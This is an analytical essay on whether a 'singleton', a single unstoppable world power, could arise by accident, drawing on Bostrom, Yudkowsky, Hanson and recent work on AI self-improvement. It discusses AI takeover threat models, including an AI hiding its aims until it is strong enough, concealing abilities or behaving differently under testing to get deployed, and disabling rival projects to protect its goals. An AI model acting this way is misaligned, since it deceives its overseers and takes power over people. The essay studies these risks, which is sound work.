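# Can a singleton built by accident have bad values, and what would make its initial values safe?

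## What is a singleton, and what are its initial values?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which nothing inside or outside it can overthrow. A world government could be a singleton, and so could a dictator or a sufficiently powerful machine. Its aims would govern a whole civilization, with no rival left to resist them. It therefore matters whether a singleton could arise by accident, with aims that nobody chose, and what would make its initial aims safe.

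Bostrom's singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization were within reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

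The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar world, which has several independent powers at the top level. The present world is multipolar because even the strongest state has rivals that can deter it, so it cannot prevent all threats to its position.

### Where the question comes from

Bostrom's note, published in a journal in 2006, is a write-up of informal remarks he had published in 2002. His *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity could go extinct or permanently lose its potential, also uses the term and presents the singleton mainly as a remedy. Bostrom worried about minds that run on computers. They could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than people do, and those that spent anything on play or other unproductive pursuits would lose ground to those that spent everything on competing. A society could tax the pure competitors to keep the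 others going, but the policy would fail if a neighbouring society declined to adopt it, because the neighbour would then outcompete it. Bostrom concluded that perhaps only a world with one independent agent at its highest level could maintain the policy. The same paper also lists the possibility that a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out the wrong goals.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed singletons on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, their main topic was how likely it is that an AI would improve itself so abruptly that it left everyone else behind. Yudkowsky defined a winner-take-all technology as one that, other things being equal, tends to leave a local party with the option of becoming a singleton. The definition appeared in the posts that followed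 Hanson and Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Autarky*, an exchange about automated manufacturing. He chose the word "option" carefully, and the definition leaves open whether the party would take it and what the party would do with the power.

Yudkowsky thought a future without a singleton, or at least some stable global rules, would be obviously abhorrent, because independent powers would waste enormous resources on defence and on racing each other to seize more. Hanson granted that people might well want a singleton if they could choose its kind, but he worried about how one would come about. In his view, a project that tells the world its AI will take over has declared something like total war, and it could provoke a serious conflict even if the AI turned out to be unable to take over.

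The disagreement continues in a later debate presented in Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*. Yudkowsky advocates a treaty banning anyone from building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). His opponent, Mark S. Miller of the Foresight Institute, answers that such a pause would make a superintelligent singleton more likely, which he considers the greatest danger.

### The forms a singleton can take

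Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine would also be one if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans, and so would a "transcending upload", a human mind copied onto a computer and then enhanced to superintelligence. Yudkowsky adds a galactic operating system whose master account obeys an 80% majority of the population.

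Two of Bostrom's examples of a singleton have no ruler. In the first, every sufficiently advanced individual or culture comes to hold fundamentally the same values. Those values, together with everyone who holds them, would be an "agency" in his broad sense. In the second, a moral code spreads that tells its followers to treat each other better than outsiders. Once enough agents accept the code and can monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders have a selfish reason to join, and the code may become universal. Bostrom adds that the code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society. A universal rule against theft would presumably not prescribe enough.

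These cases stretch the ordinary meaning of "agency", and later definitions emphasize coordination. Under the definition on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, humanity forms a singleton when it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's later book, defines a singleton as "internally coordinated and having no opponents". The breadth of the concept matters to whether a singleton could arise by accident, because a moral code can spread without anyone seizing power.

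A singleton can contain many agents who want different things. Bostrom compares it with a liberal democratic state, whose citizens pursue their own goals and may decide, directly or through representatives, what the state does. Even a machine singleton might leave daily life alone and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, so that its inhabitants hardly noticed it. It might also promote diversity if that served its goals. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of a large bureaucracy, such as rigidity or micromanagement.

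LessWrong's *Singleton* points out that any variety a singleton permits would have to stay within strict bounds, and that a singleton need not support a civilization at all. In the extreme case, it might destroy the civilization it had just come to rule, leaving a "world order" that consisted only of the ruler.

### Initial values, and why they are hard to see in advance

A singleton's initial values are the aims it has when others first become unable to stop it. Before then, others can bargain with it, restrain it or shut it down. Afterwards, any change in its aims has to come from within.

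What counts as a singleton's values depends on its form. The initial values of a world republic are whatever its institutions and voters lead it to pursue. Those of a moral code are what the code requires. Those of a machine are the goals that actually steer its behaviour, which may differ from the goals its builders wrote down. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims match those its makers or users intend. The term doesn't imply that the intended aims are good, so an AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned with the tyrant.

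The definition makes an agent's initial values hard to learn by watching it, because the agent has different incentives before it gains power. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* explains this problem, which Bostrom named. A weak agent gets more of what it wants through trade and cooperation than through force, so it cooperates whatever its ultimate aims are. It also has a reason to seem friendly, because it cannot resist operators who would shut it down or change its goals. Both reasons lapse once the agent is capable enough.

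Yudkowsky used invented numbers to describe the choice facing an "unfriendly" AI that has just gained a decisive lead over everyone else. Sharing its technology and trading would bring it 10 units of whatever it values, and taking over the universe would bring it 1,000. We can extend his example by supposing that a takeover attempt might fail and leave the AI with nothing. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 1,000 × *p*, which exceeds 10 only when *p* is above 1%. Below that, an AI with no concern for people would trade with them, just as an AI that cared about them would. An observer could therefore learn almost nothing from the AI's trading record about whether it cares about people.

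How far this holds depends on the agent. It has to understand its situation well enough to behave differently when it is weak than when it is strong, and a cruder system might reveal its aims early. Hanson also raised a practical doubt, asking whether an AI's creators could discover its aims by slowing its growth as it approached human level. That would help if the warning signs appeared before the AI learned to hide them, and if the creators were able to slow it. If growth is as fast as Yudkowsky describes, they might not be able to.

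The problem can also arise without deceit. An agent or political movement that has never held power over everyone has never faced the choices that such power brings, so even its sincere conduct in opposition is weak evidence of how it would govern a world without opponents.

### Three kinds of accident

An accidental singleton has power or values that the people who built or founded it did not intend. For example, an uploaded mind might deliberately make itself superintelligent and seize the world. The technicians who copied it may not have intended this, so from their point of view the singleton is an accident.

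People sometimes intend a singleton's values but not its power. This could happen with Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code if each party accepts what the code says and joins to get the better treatment that members give each other, but none of them set out to create a supreme agency. Similarly, a company might build an AI that serves its customers well, as intended, and then find that the AI is able to become a singleton. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI, has a related category, "bigger than expected", for harm from AI whose creators expected it to have no major effect on society.

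Someone who wants the power can also get the values wrong. Yudkowsky complained of AI projects whose founders pick "Libertarianism!" or "Social democracy!" as the goal. He thought a project at that level of competence would destroy the world, whichever goal it chose. The corresponding category in *TASRA* is "worse than expected", where the creators expect a large effect and it turns out harmful by mistake. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* argues that if prevailing development methods led directly to powerful enough AI, and nobody took specific countermeasures, the systems would be likely to end up aiming to defeat humanity, even though people had built and deployed them for good ends.

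There are also accidents in which nobody intended either the power or the values. In Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. To find the answer, it turns the whole solar system into a vast calculating device, killing the person who asked. That person wanted an answer and did not mean to create a ruler, let alone one that valued computation above everything else.

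In practice, the distinction between accident and design can blur, as Bostrom says of weapons. States deliberately build nuclear arsenals and put them on hair-trigger alert, which creates a risk of accidental war. A deliberate race for a decisive technology could similarly produce an unintended singleton.

Writers on AI risk often leave intent vague. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from published documents, records how each document presents the cause of a risk. For the centralization of power and the unfair distribution of benefits, 35% presented the risk as intentional, 33% as unintentional and 31% as neither clearly. This suggests that people who warn about concentrated power are often warning about different things. The figures don't measure how likely power is to become concentrated intentionally or unintentionally, and they cover concentrations of power far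 short of a singleton.

### Four ways for the values to be bad

A singleton is not an accident if somebody fully intended its power and values, but it can still be terrible. So we need to describe separately what makes its values bad and how they came about.

Values can be bad through indifference to people. The calculating device in Bostrom's example is not hostile to the person it kills, but its goal does not take people into account. Yudkowsky's standard example is an AI that maximizes the number of paperclips. If it could become a singleton and no binding treaty held it back, it would use all available resources to make paperclips, including the atoms in human bodies.

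Most people would consider a cruel singleton worse than an indifferent one, because it would produce suffering, while an indifferent one would leave a world empty of anything people value. Bostrom writes that a world reflecting the preferences of one egoistic upload would, in the worst case, be "worse than worthless". Yudkowsky's example is a vast population of captive minds owned by the digital descendant of a serial killer, who can fend off every rescuer. He offered it as an argument *for* global rules, since a world of many independent owners has no way to stop such a person. If the cruel agent were itself the singleton, there would be no rescuers. Both examples start from a human mind, perhaps because cruelty seems to need something closer to human psychology, while indifference needs only a goal that leaves people out.

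Other singletons would serve only one group. Bostrom imagines a few owners or designers who control the first superintelligence and choose its goals, so that the future reflects their idiosyncratic values. This could happen even if the AI were perfectly aligned with its owners, and everyone else would live only as long as the owners allowed it.

Finally, the values may be decent but unable to improve. Bostrom's example is a religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and uses surveillance or mind control to make its government impossible to overthrow, which permanently limits what humanity can become. Life under that government might be tolerable, but the harm lies in value lock-in, where one set of values governs the future and can no longer be changed. If a world government had been founded in 1700 on the respectable opinion of the time, with no means of amendment,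 slavery would probably still be legal.

Some of these judgments are easier to defend than others. Bostrom admits that nobody can say which futures fall short without some view of what is desirable, though he thinks certain scenarios would count as failures on most reasonable views. Indifference and cruelty on a world scale are clearly among them. But a singleton that serves one group will look good to that group, and an order that can never change will look good to those who already agree with it, so anyone who calls either one bad has to give a moral argument.

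## Could a singleton be built by accident?

A singleton could be built by accident if one project got so far ahead that nobody else could stop it, without anyone planning this or noticing in time. How likely this is depends mainly on how fast the technology improves and how easily rivals can copy each improvement.

### Three technology landscapes

Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination* and his later exchanges with Hanson describe smooth, steep and cliff-like technology landscapes. In a smooth landscape, nobody comes to dominate, even if every participant keeps its discoveries secret. In a steep one, the outcome depends on whether the participants share their discoveries. A project that keeps its discoveries secret can compound them until it dominates the rest. If the participants share, the leader contributes only a small fraction of the progress and can't dominate anyone.

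Sharing may not help if there are cliffs. The participants could trade everything they know up to a certain point, and then one of them could make a further discovery that lets it take over the world. Yudkowsky also counted it as a cliff if a project could stop sharing, keep watching what the others published, and still get far enough ahead on its own.

He thought nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of atoms) was probably steep and that AI had cliffs. In a steep landscape, a singleton requires somebody to decide not to share, and Hanson's fear that people could start a total war by expecting one makes sense there. On a cliff, a project that had shared everything and meant no harm could still end up able to rule.

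Yudkowsky expected cliffs partly because some technologies need few outside suppliers. Someone given a modern computer in 1950 could not have used it to take over the world, because making more computers requires a chip industry. They might have been able to with a factory that could copy itself and a library of designs. If software also does the research, its owner no longer depends on outside researchers, and each improvement speeds up the search for the next one.

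Yudkowsky illustrated this with a race to copy human minds onto computers, in a world that already has extremely fast hardware. One team gets its copies working a day before anyone else. They run at 10,000 times human speed, so an hour gives them about a year of work, which they use to reach 100,000 times human speed. The next hour gives them about ten years. He did not offer this as a forecast, and he said it would not happen if the first copies arrived while computers were still slow, because a mind running at a hundredth of human speed gives its owner no special advantage. The sudden lead comes from computing power that already exists but that nobody knows how to use until one discovery makes it possible.

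### An AI that outgrows its makers

In the scenario Yudkowsky considered the main nightmare, the programmers only partly understand intelligence. They can find tricks that work without knowing why they work. They build a mind that is much faster than they are but less clever, and it starts making low-quality improvements to itself.

What happens next depends on a number he called *k*, a term from nuclear physics. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, and the reaction grows when *k* is above 1. Here we can read it as the number of equally useful improvements that each improvement leads to. If *k* is above 1, the AI climbs to the level of a very smart human. At that point it can understand AI theory for itself and begins to improve much faster, even though its programmers may have wanted only a useful program.

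Yudkowsky also allowed for a more gradual path, in which an AI performs many tasks well but is poor at modifying itself, and researchers steadily improve it to average human ability. He thought this less likely and said that if it happened, it would count against his view to some degree. He did not think such an AI could keep improving smoothly far beyond the smartest humans without ever taking off.

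The record since then looks more like the gentler path. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe smooth, steady historical progress in AI algorithms and report that measured ability has risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. This is evidence against an early cliff, but it doesn't rule out a later one.

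Yudkowsky also argued that the gains would stay inside one system. AI programs in 2008 differed so much in design that they could hardly share what they had learned. Even two copies of the same program, shown the same apple, might store the idea of it in incompatible ways. He inferred that each AI would do its own learning.

That barrier is lower now. Burtsev (2026) points out in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that AI developers watch their competitors, reuse software, hire from the same labour market and sometimes have access to the same models. An improvement in one laboratory can therefore make another more productive.

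Trade between AI systems might not protect people, though. Yudkowsky thought that several unfriendly AIs could advance together, trade improvements, reach a compromise among themselves and take off at the same time. If they then acted as one agency, they would count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition, even though none of them had pulled ahead.

### Why a leader might not tolerate rivals

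An AI that could become a singleton would have a reason to do so if it had almost any lasting goal. Suppose its goal is to protect a particular forest for as long as possible. A rival of similar strength might later want the land, or might change the AI's goal. Preventing such rivals from arising is therefore an instrumental goal, one the AI pursues because it serves another goal. The AI might disable other AI projects to protect the forest, just as it would guard against fire. If this worked, its makers would have created a singleton when they only meant to protect a forest.

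Fast growth strengthens this reason. In the race to copy minds that Yudkowsky describes, the leading team could publish its methods and let everyone catch up. It would then have to trust that none of its partners was hiding a trick that made their copies run ten times faster, since such an advantage could compound within a day. Even a well-meaning team might decide that the risk was too great.

The argument is weaker for an AI that cares only about finishing today's task, because a rival that appears next year can't interfere with that. It is also weaker for an AI that strongly dislikes using force or could do fairly well without it. With Yudkowsky's invented payoffs, a takeover attempt was worthwhile at any chance of success above 1%. If peaceful coexistence brought the AI 900 units instead of 10, that threshold would rise to 90%. So the argument depends heavily on how much the AI would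 lose by living with others, and we can't work that out just from the fact that power is useful for most goals.

### Hanson's doubts about a sudden lead

Hanson found the speed hardest to believe. As he understood Yudkowsky, an AI would go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, perhaps doubling its ability every hour. Nothing in past growth suggested such a rate, and most of the AI researchers he had talked to did not expect it. For him the key issue was how long this growth would take compared with one team's lead over another and the time others need to react. If it takes longer than these, rivals can catch up and governments can step in.

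Yudkowsky answered that human brains, which don't get faster, had produced all the past growth. If computing power doubles every eighteen months when people do the research, letting the computers do it should make the growth rate rise. He also noted that the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same architecture, and took this as a sign that evolution had not run into steeply diminishing returns. Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show this. He is surely right that a comparison of two species can't tell us how quickly software would improve itself. But no economy has ever had machines do its research, so the lack of a precedent is weaker evidence here than it would be for an ordinary invention.

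Hanson also objected that a small group would depend on outside suppliers. In his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*, he argued that futurists habitually overestimate how self-sufficient future technologies will be. Advances in each part of the world depend on advances everywhere else. For a small group to take over, its field would have to progress without outside help, and that progress alone would have to be enough to defeat everyone else. He admitted that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but argued that groups that trade do too and remain far ahead.

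In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that most innovation consists of many small steps and occasional bigger ones, so he thought human-level AI was unlikely to arrive without much warning. He has also argued that a sudden takeover would need an advance that combines three rare features: it is unusually large, it improves abilities broadly, and one project keeps it secret for a long time.

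I find the point about suppliers stronger than the one about precedent. An AI that can rewrite its own code still needs chips and electricity, and sometimes experiments that take a fixed amount of time. Yudkowsky's scenario is most plausible where software alone can produce a large improvement.

### What a lead is worth

Some arithmetic shows why the two men disagreed so much about small leads. Suppose two projects grow in the same way, and one is ahead by a fixed amount of time. The leader's advantage is then

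2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

If capability doubles every four months, a leader with a 13-week lead is about 1.7 times as capable as its rival (2^0.75). If capability doubles every week, the same lead makes it 8,192 times as capable (2^13).

| Lead | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.04 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 6.5 weeks | 1.3 | 2.8 | 91 |
| 13 weeks | 1.7 | 8 | 8,192 |

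The leader doesn't have to do anything new to gain this advantage. Both projects might start out doubling every four months and later double every week, with the follower always 13 weeks behind. Once both are doubling weekly, the leader's advantage has grown from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 8,192, although the gap in time has not changed. Two ordinary commercial rivals could end up in this position without intending to.

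Copying can also reduce the leader's advantage. If the follower halves the time gap by studying the leader's products, the advantage at weekly doubling falls from a factor of 8,192 to about 91. The same formula applies to reaction times. If a government needed 13 weeks to respond to a warning, the system would by then be 1.7 times as capable with slower growth, or 8,192 times as capable with weekly doubling.

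These ratios measure whatever is doubling, which may be something like research output, and they don't translate directly into power over the world. A project with 8,192 times its rival's research output could still have to wait for a factory to be built. Growth also has to continue for the whole period, and a needed resource could easily run out during 13 weeks of weekly doubling. At four-month doubling, a lead of this size looks like an ordinary business advantage and seems unlikely to produce a singleton.

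### Power that nobody recognised

A project might also build a singleton without knowing it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change even by unanimous agreement. A prepotent technology need not be a singleton, because it could consist of many systems with no common direction. But many of the routes to prepotent technology could equally lead to an accidental singleton.

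They don't assume that such a technology would be more intelligent than people in every respect. It might be very good at science and engineering, or at persuading nations to hand over their resources. Or it might copy itself too quickly for anyone to respond, as a virus can kill a large animal without being cleverer than it. But a technology that only copied itself would hardly count as a decision-making agency, so this last case is a poor model for a singleton.

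In one example, a group deploys an AI system that manages machine-learning work online but lacks a key ability it would need to become unstoppable. Around the same time, another group publishes an open-source algorithm, which the system finds and uses to acquire that ability. Neither group is solely responsible for the result.

A single team can also make this mistake. It may deploy a harmless system and not notice it growing more powerful, or its tests may miss that a system is already unstoppable, so the team releases it. The tests could fail because the system hides its abilities in order to get deployed. They could also fail without any planning by the system, because if developers reject every system that displays a dangerous ability, those that pass will include some whose dangerous abilities happened not to show.

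Hanson thinks owners who heavily test and monitor a profitable AI are quite unlikely to miss a radical change in it. That seems reasonable for slow changes, but less so if the system can tell when it is being tested.

Other developers may know exactly how powerful their system is but be wrong about its aims. Critch and Krueger argue that a team that underestimates its system's power is more likely to have misjudged its aims too, because it will have based its safety work on false assumptions. Developers may also understand the danger and lose control anyway, because someone releases the system by mistake, hackers steal it, or a running copy finds a way to get itself deployed.

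An AI can become unstoppable without changing if people lose the means to control it. A war, for example, could destroy the resources they would have used. Tests of the AI alone would not reveal this risk.

Critch and Krueger also describe an economy of autonomous companies that gradually replaces human institutions and can eventually expand without people. Nobody would be responsible for the economy as a whole. It would become a singleton only if the companies acted together. While they competed, the world would remain multipolar, even if humans had little say in it.

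They mainly expect that no singleton will form. Soon after one powerful AI system exists, its creators will have reasons to sell copies, other research groups will want to reproduce it, and outsiders will demand a share of control. The creators may also disagree about what to do with it. There would probably be enough time for all of this at four-month doubling, but there might not be at weekly doubling.

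### Does AI research already accelerate itself?

Whether doubling times will shorten depends on how much each generation of AI helps build the next. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask when this feedback would be strong enough for AI progress to speed up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

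They trace one improvement around the loop. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the research organisation Epoch AI scores models. Suppose a new model scores one point higher.

1. Researchers who use the model become more productive by some percentage. The calculation has to find how large this must be.
2. In the past, research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both grown about threefold a year. So a 1% increase in research effort should eventually bring about 1% more efficiency.
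3. Efficiency then raises ability. On Epoch AI's data, multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index.

The loop returns at least the one point it started with only if research effort rises by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5) for each point. This is the same kind of threshold as Yudkowsky's *k* = 1.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so each point would lead to a little under 0.6 of a further point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

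This rough average could overstate or understate what a point is worth now. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but they also think the value of a point is rising. Suppose the first 8 of those 16 points made no difference to productivity and the last 8 brought the whole fourfold gain. Each recent point would then be worth about 19%, which is above the threshold, or about 9% if the true gain was only twofold. The evidence so far can't distinguish these cases, so I would not put much weight on the conclusion that the threshold still lies ahead.

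The developers' own reports point towards stronger feedback. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures show heavy use of AI in research but don't measure how much sooner the next model arrives, and each company was reporting on its own products.

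Crossing the threshold would not by itself produce the growth that Yudkowsky described. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a feedback loop doesn't imply runaway growth, because hardware, data, energy or human decisions may limit it. Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts that stall. If software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Acceleration might also stay confined to tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. A project that was far ahead only in those tasks would be less likely to be unstoppable than one that was ahead in everything.

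Burtsev's model, which is theoretical and doesn't forecast dates, has another limit on speed. Improvements take effect only once developers have built and tested a successor system. If each improvement led to two more of the same size and a successor took three months, the effect of an improvement could double no faster than about every three months, however many chips the developers bought. Burtsev also shows that feedback just above the threshold looks much like ordinary fast progress at first. Developers could therefore cross the threshold without realising it, which is how an accidental singleton would begin.

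The same model bears on whether one project would keep the gains. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 of a further improvement there and 0.6 at the other. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they accelerate because each improvement leads to 1.2 more. If one laboratory stops sharing but keeps learning from the other, its own improvements no longer come back to it through its rival, and the feedback in the whole system drops to 0.6. That laboratory would be ahead, but neither would still be accelerating. Once a laboratory's own feedback exceeds 1, however, it can withdraw and continue to accelerate alone.

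## Would its values be bad, and could they be corrected later?

A project that gains unstoppable power by accident will rule with whatever aims it has at that moment. The usual argument that those aims would be bad rests on three claims: being intelligent doesn't give an agent good aims, almost any aims give it a reason to gather power, and aims that leave room for people are so rare that a process not directed at them would fail to produce them. This argument is about machines. A singleton run by people starts with human aims, but it can still go wrong through cruelty, selfishness or corruption.

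### Intelligence and final goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent it was. Intelligence here means only skill at solving problems and reaching goals. *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, a later defence of the thesis, compares it to David Hume's eighteenth-century claim that reason and morality are independent.

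A chess program is a simple example of this. It searches through possible moves and picks the one with the highest score. If the programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search picks the move most likely to lose.

Very simple minds can't have some goals. A thermostat can't want world peace, because it has no way to represent it. One commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a LessWrong post, thinks such cases refute the thesis. They do limit it, but only where intelligence is low, since a superintelligence could easily represent paperclips.

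The orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible. It implies that a system clever enough to take over wouldn't necessarily be good, but it gives no probabilities. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an EA Forum post, rightly criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then relying on a much stronger one, that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship in practice and that alignment is therefore extremely unlikely. A deck of cards can be in any order, but a deck fresh from the factory is almost always sorted by suit. Similarly, to know which goals a powerful AI is likely to have, we need to know how its makers produce it.

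### Power as a means to other ends

Bostrom also argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to design bridges both need computers and electricity, and both will achieve less if someone switches them off. The AI that disabled its rivals to protect a forest was following the same logic. People occupy land, use electricity and can switch machines off, so an AI that places no value on them has reasons to get them out of the way.

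Yudkowsky's payoff comparison, 10 units for trading and 1,000 for taking over, favours a takeover only if the AI is likely enough to win. It also assumes that nothing the AI does to people along the way counts against the result. Changing either assumption can reverse the choice:

| The AI's situation | Trading | Attempting a takeover | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to people, certain to win | 10 | 1,000 | Take over |
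| Indifferent, 0.5% chance of winning, gets nothing if it fails | 10 | 5 | Trade |
| Indifferent, 30% chance of winning, loses 500 if it fails | 10 | −50 | Trade |
| Certain to win, but counts the harm to people as a loss of 995 | 10 | 5 | Trade |

In general, let *p* be the chance of success, *F* the value of a failed attempt and *H* the weight that the AI gives to the harm it would do by winning. An attempt then beats trading when

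*p* × (1,000 − *H*) + (1 − *p*) × *F* > 10.

Hanson agreed that an AI which saw itself in a total war would fight rather than trade, but he objected that Yudkowsky had not defined "unfriendly". If the word means that the AI cares about nothing people care about, the comparison shows what an indifferent AI would do, but not how likely an AI is to be indifferent.

An AI that cares about people might still take power. If it could do so without hurting anyone, *H* would be zero and it would stand to gain the full 1,000. Yudkowsky insisted that some possible agents, given the option of becoming a singleton, would not kill people, starve them or tell them how to live.

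Nobody can stop an accidental singleton, so the assumption that it would win easily already holds. The case for expecting a catastrophe therefore depends on the assumption that it would be indifferent to people.

### How small the target is

Those who expect indifference usually think human values have many parts, and a world missing even one of them could be worthless to us. Suppose a decent set of values has 20 parts, and a process has an independent 90% chance of getting each part right. It will get all 20 right about 12% of the time (0.9^20). With 100 parts, it will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts.

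This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the parts are independent. If a single learning process produces them all together, the chance of getting them all right could stay near 90% however many there are. Participants in the discussion of *Orthogonality is expensive* disagree about roughly this. Some think human values are so narrow that almost any disturbance would make an AI miss them, while others think they are broad and fuzzy enough that an AI that is slightly off would still have them.

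The range of values that count as good also depends on how good a future we require. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that a truly great future is a narrow target that even a civilization with great abundance could miss. That is a far higher standard than a world in which people stay alive and free. A singleton could fall well short of the best possible future and still be acceptable to most people.

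An AI's goals aren't random either, because training favours some motives over others. Under the "behavioral selection model" from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, we should expect an AI to have motives that make it behave in ways that get those motives selected. But several motives can lead to the same behaviour and so earn the same score in training. An AI that serves customers well may want to help them, may want the reward that follows, or may want something unrelated and help only because its developers would otherwise retrain it.

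"Undirected" is therefore an exaggeration. Training strongly shapes how an AI behaves during training, but it has a much weaker influence on which motives the AI acquires when those motives would lead to different behavior only once nobody could stop it. The small-target argument requires only that this influence be weak, so a way to train motives directly would answer it.

### Would a clever enough mind find moral truth?

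Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that no argument can persuade every possible mind. This is his answer to the common objection that a mind much wiser than ours would discover what is right and then do it. Suppose that a moral argument persuades some machine, and that a transistor inside it puts out +3 volts when the machine assents. An engineer could build a nearly identical machine with an extra part that switches the output to −3 volts at that moment. The second machine would receive the same argument and reject it.

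Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of learning from evidence. If someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, a standard rule puts the chance that the next ball is red at (4 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or 5/7. A mind that started from a different assumption about the barrel could apply probability theory just as correctly and arrive at 2/7. Removing every starting assumption wouldn't make a mind perfectly impartial, because it could then draw no conclusions at all.

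This refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees goodness, but not the weaker claim that the minds people are likely to build would tend towards goodness as they became wiser. The machine with the extra part is possible, but somebody would have to make a deliberate effort to build it.

*The domain of orthogonality* challenges the thesis itself more strongly. If moral truths are self-motivating, so that nobody can fully grasp one without wanting to act on it, then many combinations of high intelligence and bad goals are impossible. Bostrom answers that an agent could be superb at planning while lacking whatever faculty is needed to fully grasp moral truth. Such an agent would be just as dangerous, though philosophers might refuse to call it fully rational.

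One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed giving an AI a great deal of knowledge about what people think is right and wrong, and letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would make that judgment and where it would come from. The commenter replied that if people already knew what the code was, the AI wouldn't be smarter than they are. The commenter has a point, since chess programmers can't predict their programs' moves. But chess programmers do choose what counts as winning, and nobody would have chosen an accidental singleton's standard with ruling the world in mind.

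A more modest version of the objection appeals to usefulness. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* grants that Hume's separation of facts from values seems strong for an AI's final goal, but finds it weak for how the AI pursues that goal. A comment on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* gives an example of how incentives could produce shared values. In it, agents who knew only an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other, would converge on cooperation.

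We can work out when this holds. Suppose that each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, and that a player who betrays a cooperating partner gets 5. A betrayed partner never cooperates again, and after each round there is a chance *d* of another. Steady cooperation is then at least as good as betrayal when

3 ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d* ≥ ½. Agents who will probably meet again have a selfish reason to treat each other well. A singleton has no such reason, because nobody it betrays can retaliate. Whatever morality grows out of dealings between equals loses its support when one party stops having equals.

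### Selection for intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, denies that an AI able to reflect on and improve itself would keep a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, that it happened to pick up in training. The essay does accept that a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly and not care about it.

The essay argues that such loyalty puts the AI at a disadvantage. As the AI learns deeper physics, it has to keep translating "paperclip", a rough human category, into its new description of the world. It also has to turn down changes to its motives that would make it more effective. Meanwhile, it competes with AIs that value capability for its own sake and have neither constraint. The essay concludes that systems that pursue intelligence itself would win. It draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who argues that drives such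 as self-preservation and gathering resources start as means and become ends. Some of its evidence comes from humans. Evolution gave our ancestors an urge to explore the next valley, and their descendants map the radiation left over from the early universe.

How much this matters depends on how much the AI's values slow its growth. Suppose that loyalty to paperclips slows it by 1%. By the time a rival has doubled in size 100 times, the paperclip maximizer has doubled 99 times. If it started one doubling ahead, the rival has only just caught up, and 100 doublings multiply a system's size by about 10^30. A handicap this small would take far too long to undo even a modest lead. A 30% handicap would erase the same lead much sooner, but nobody has measured how large the handicap would be.

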